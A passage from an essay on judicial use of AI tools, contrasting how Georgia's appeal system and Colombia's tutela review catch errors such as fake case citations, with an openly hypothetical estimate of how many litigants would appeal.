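A litigant who notices an error still has to appeal, which can take time and money. In *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024), the wife had a lawyer on appeal but needed permission from the Court of Appeals of Georgia, which granted it in July 2024 and ruled almost a year later. She had filed her petition in October 2023, so she waited about 20 months to win a new hearing. Georgia also requires appellants to pay for the transcript when the appeal depends on the evidence. She managed without one because the fake cases were visible in the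 order, but someone appealing over a misattributed admission would probably have to pay.

These obstacles add up. Suppose half of the 46 wrong judgments in the earlier example are against people with lawyers. If the lawyers spot 60% of the errors and half of those clients appeal, there will be about seven appeals. If people without lawyers spot 10% of the errors in their cases and a fifth of the people who spot one appeal, there will probably be one appeal at most. The percentages are invented, but if courts judged AI tools by the number of successful appeals, a gap like this would make the tools look safest in the courts where the fewest people have lawyers.

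Colombia's system relies less on the litigant. The mother in T-323, who lived in extreme poverty, had won her case and had no reason to complain about ChatGPT. Her claim was a *tutela*, an informal procedure for protecting basic rights, and the law required the lower court to send the file to the Constitutional Court for possible review. A first panel declined to take the case, but a second accepted it after the two judges and the Ombudsman intervened. The court could also grant more than the mother had requested. She had asked for transport to her son's therapy sessions, and the court ordered the insurer to cover his other medical appointments too.
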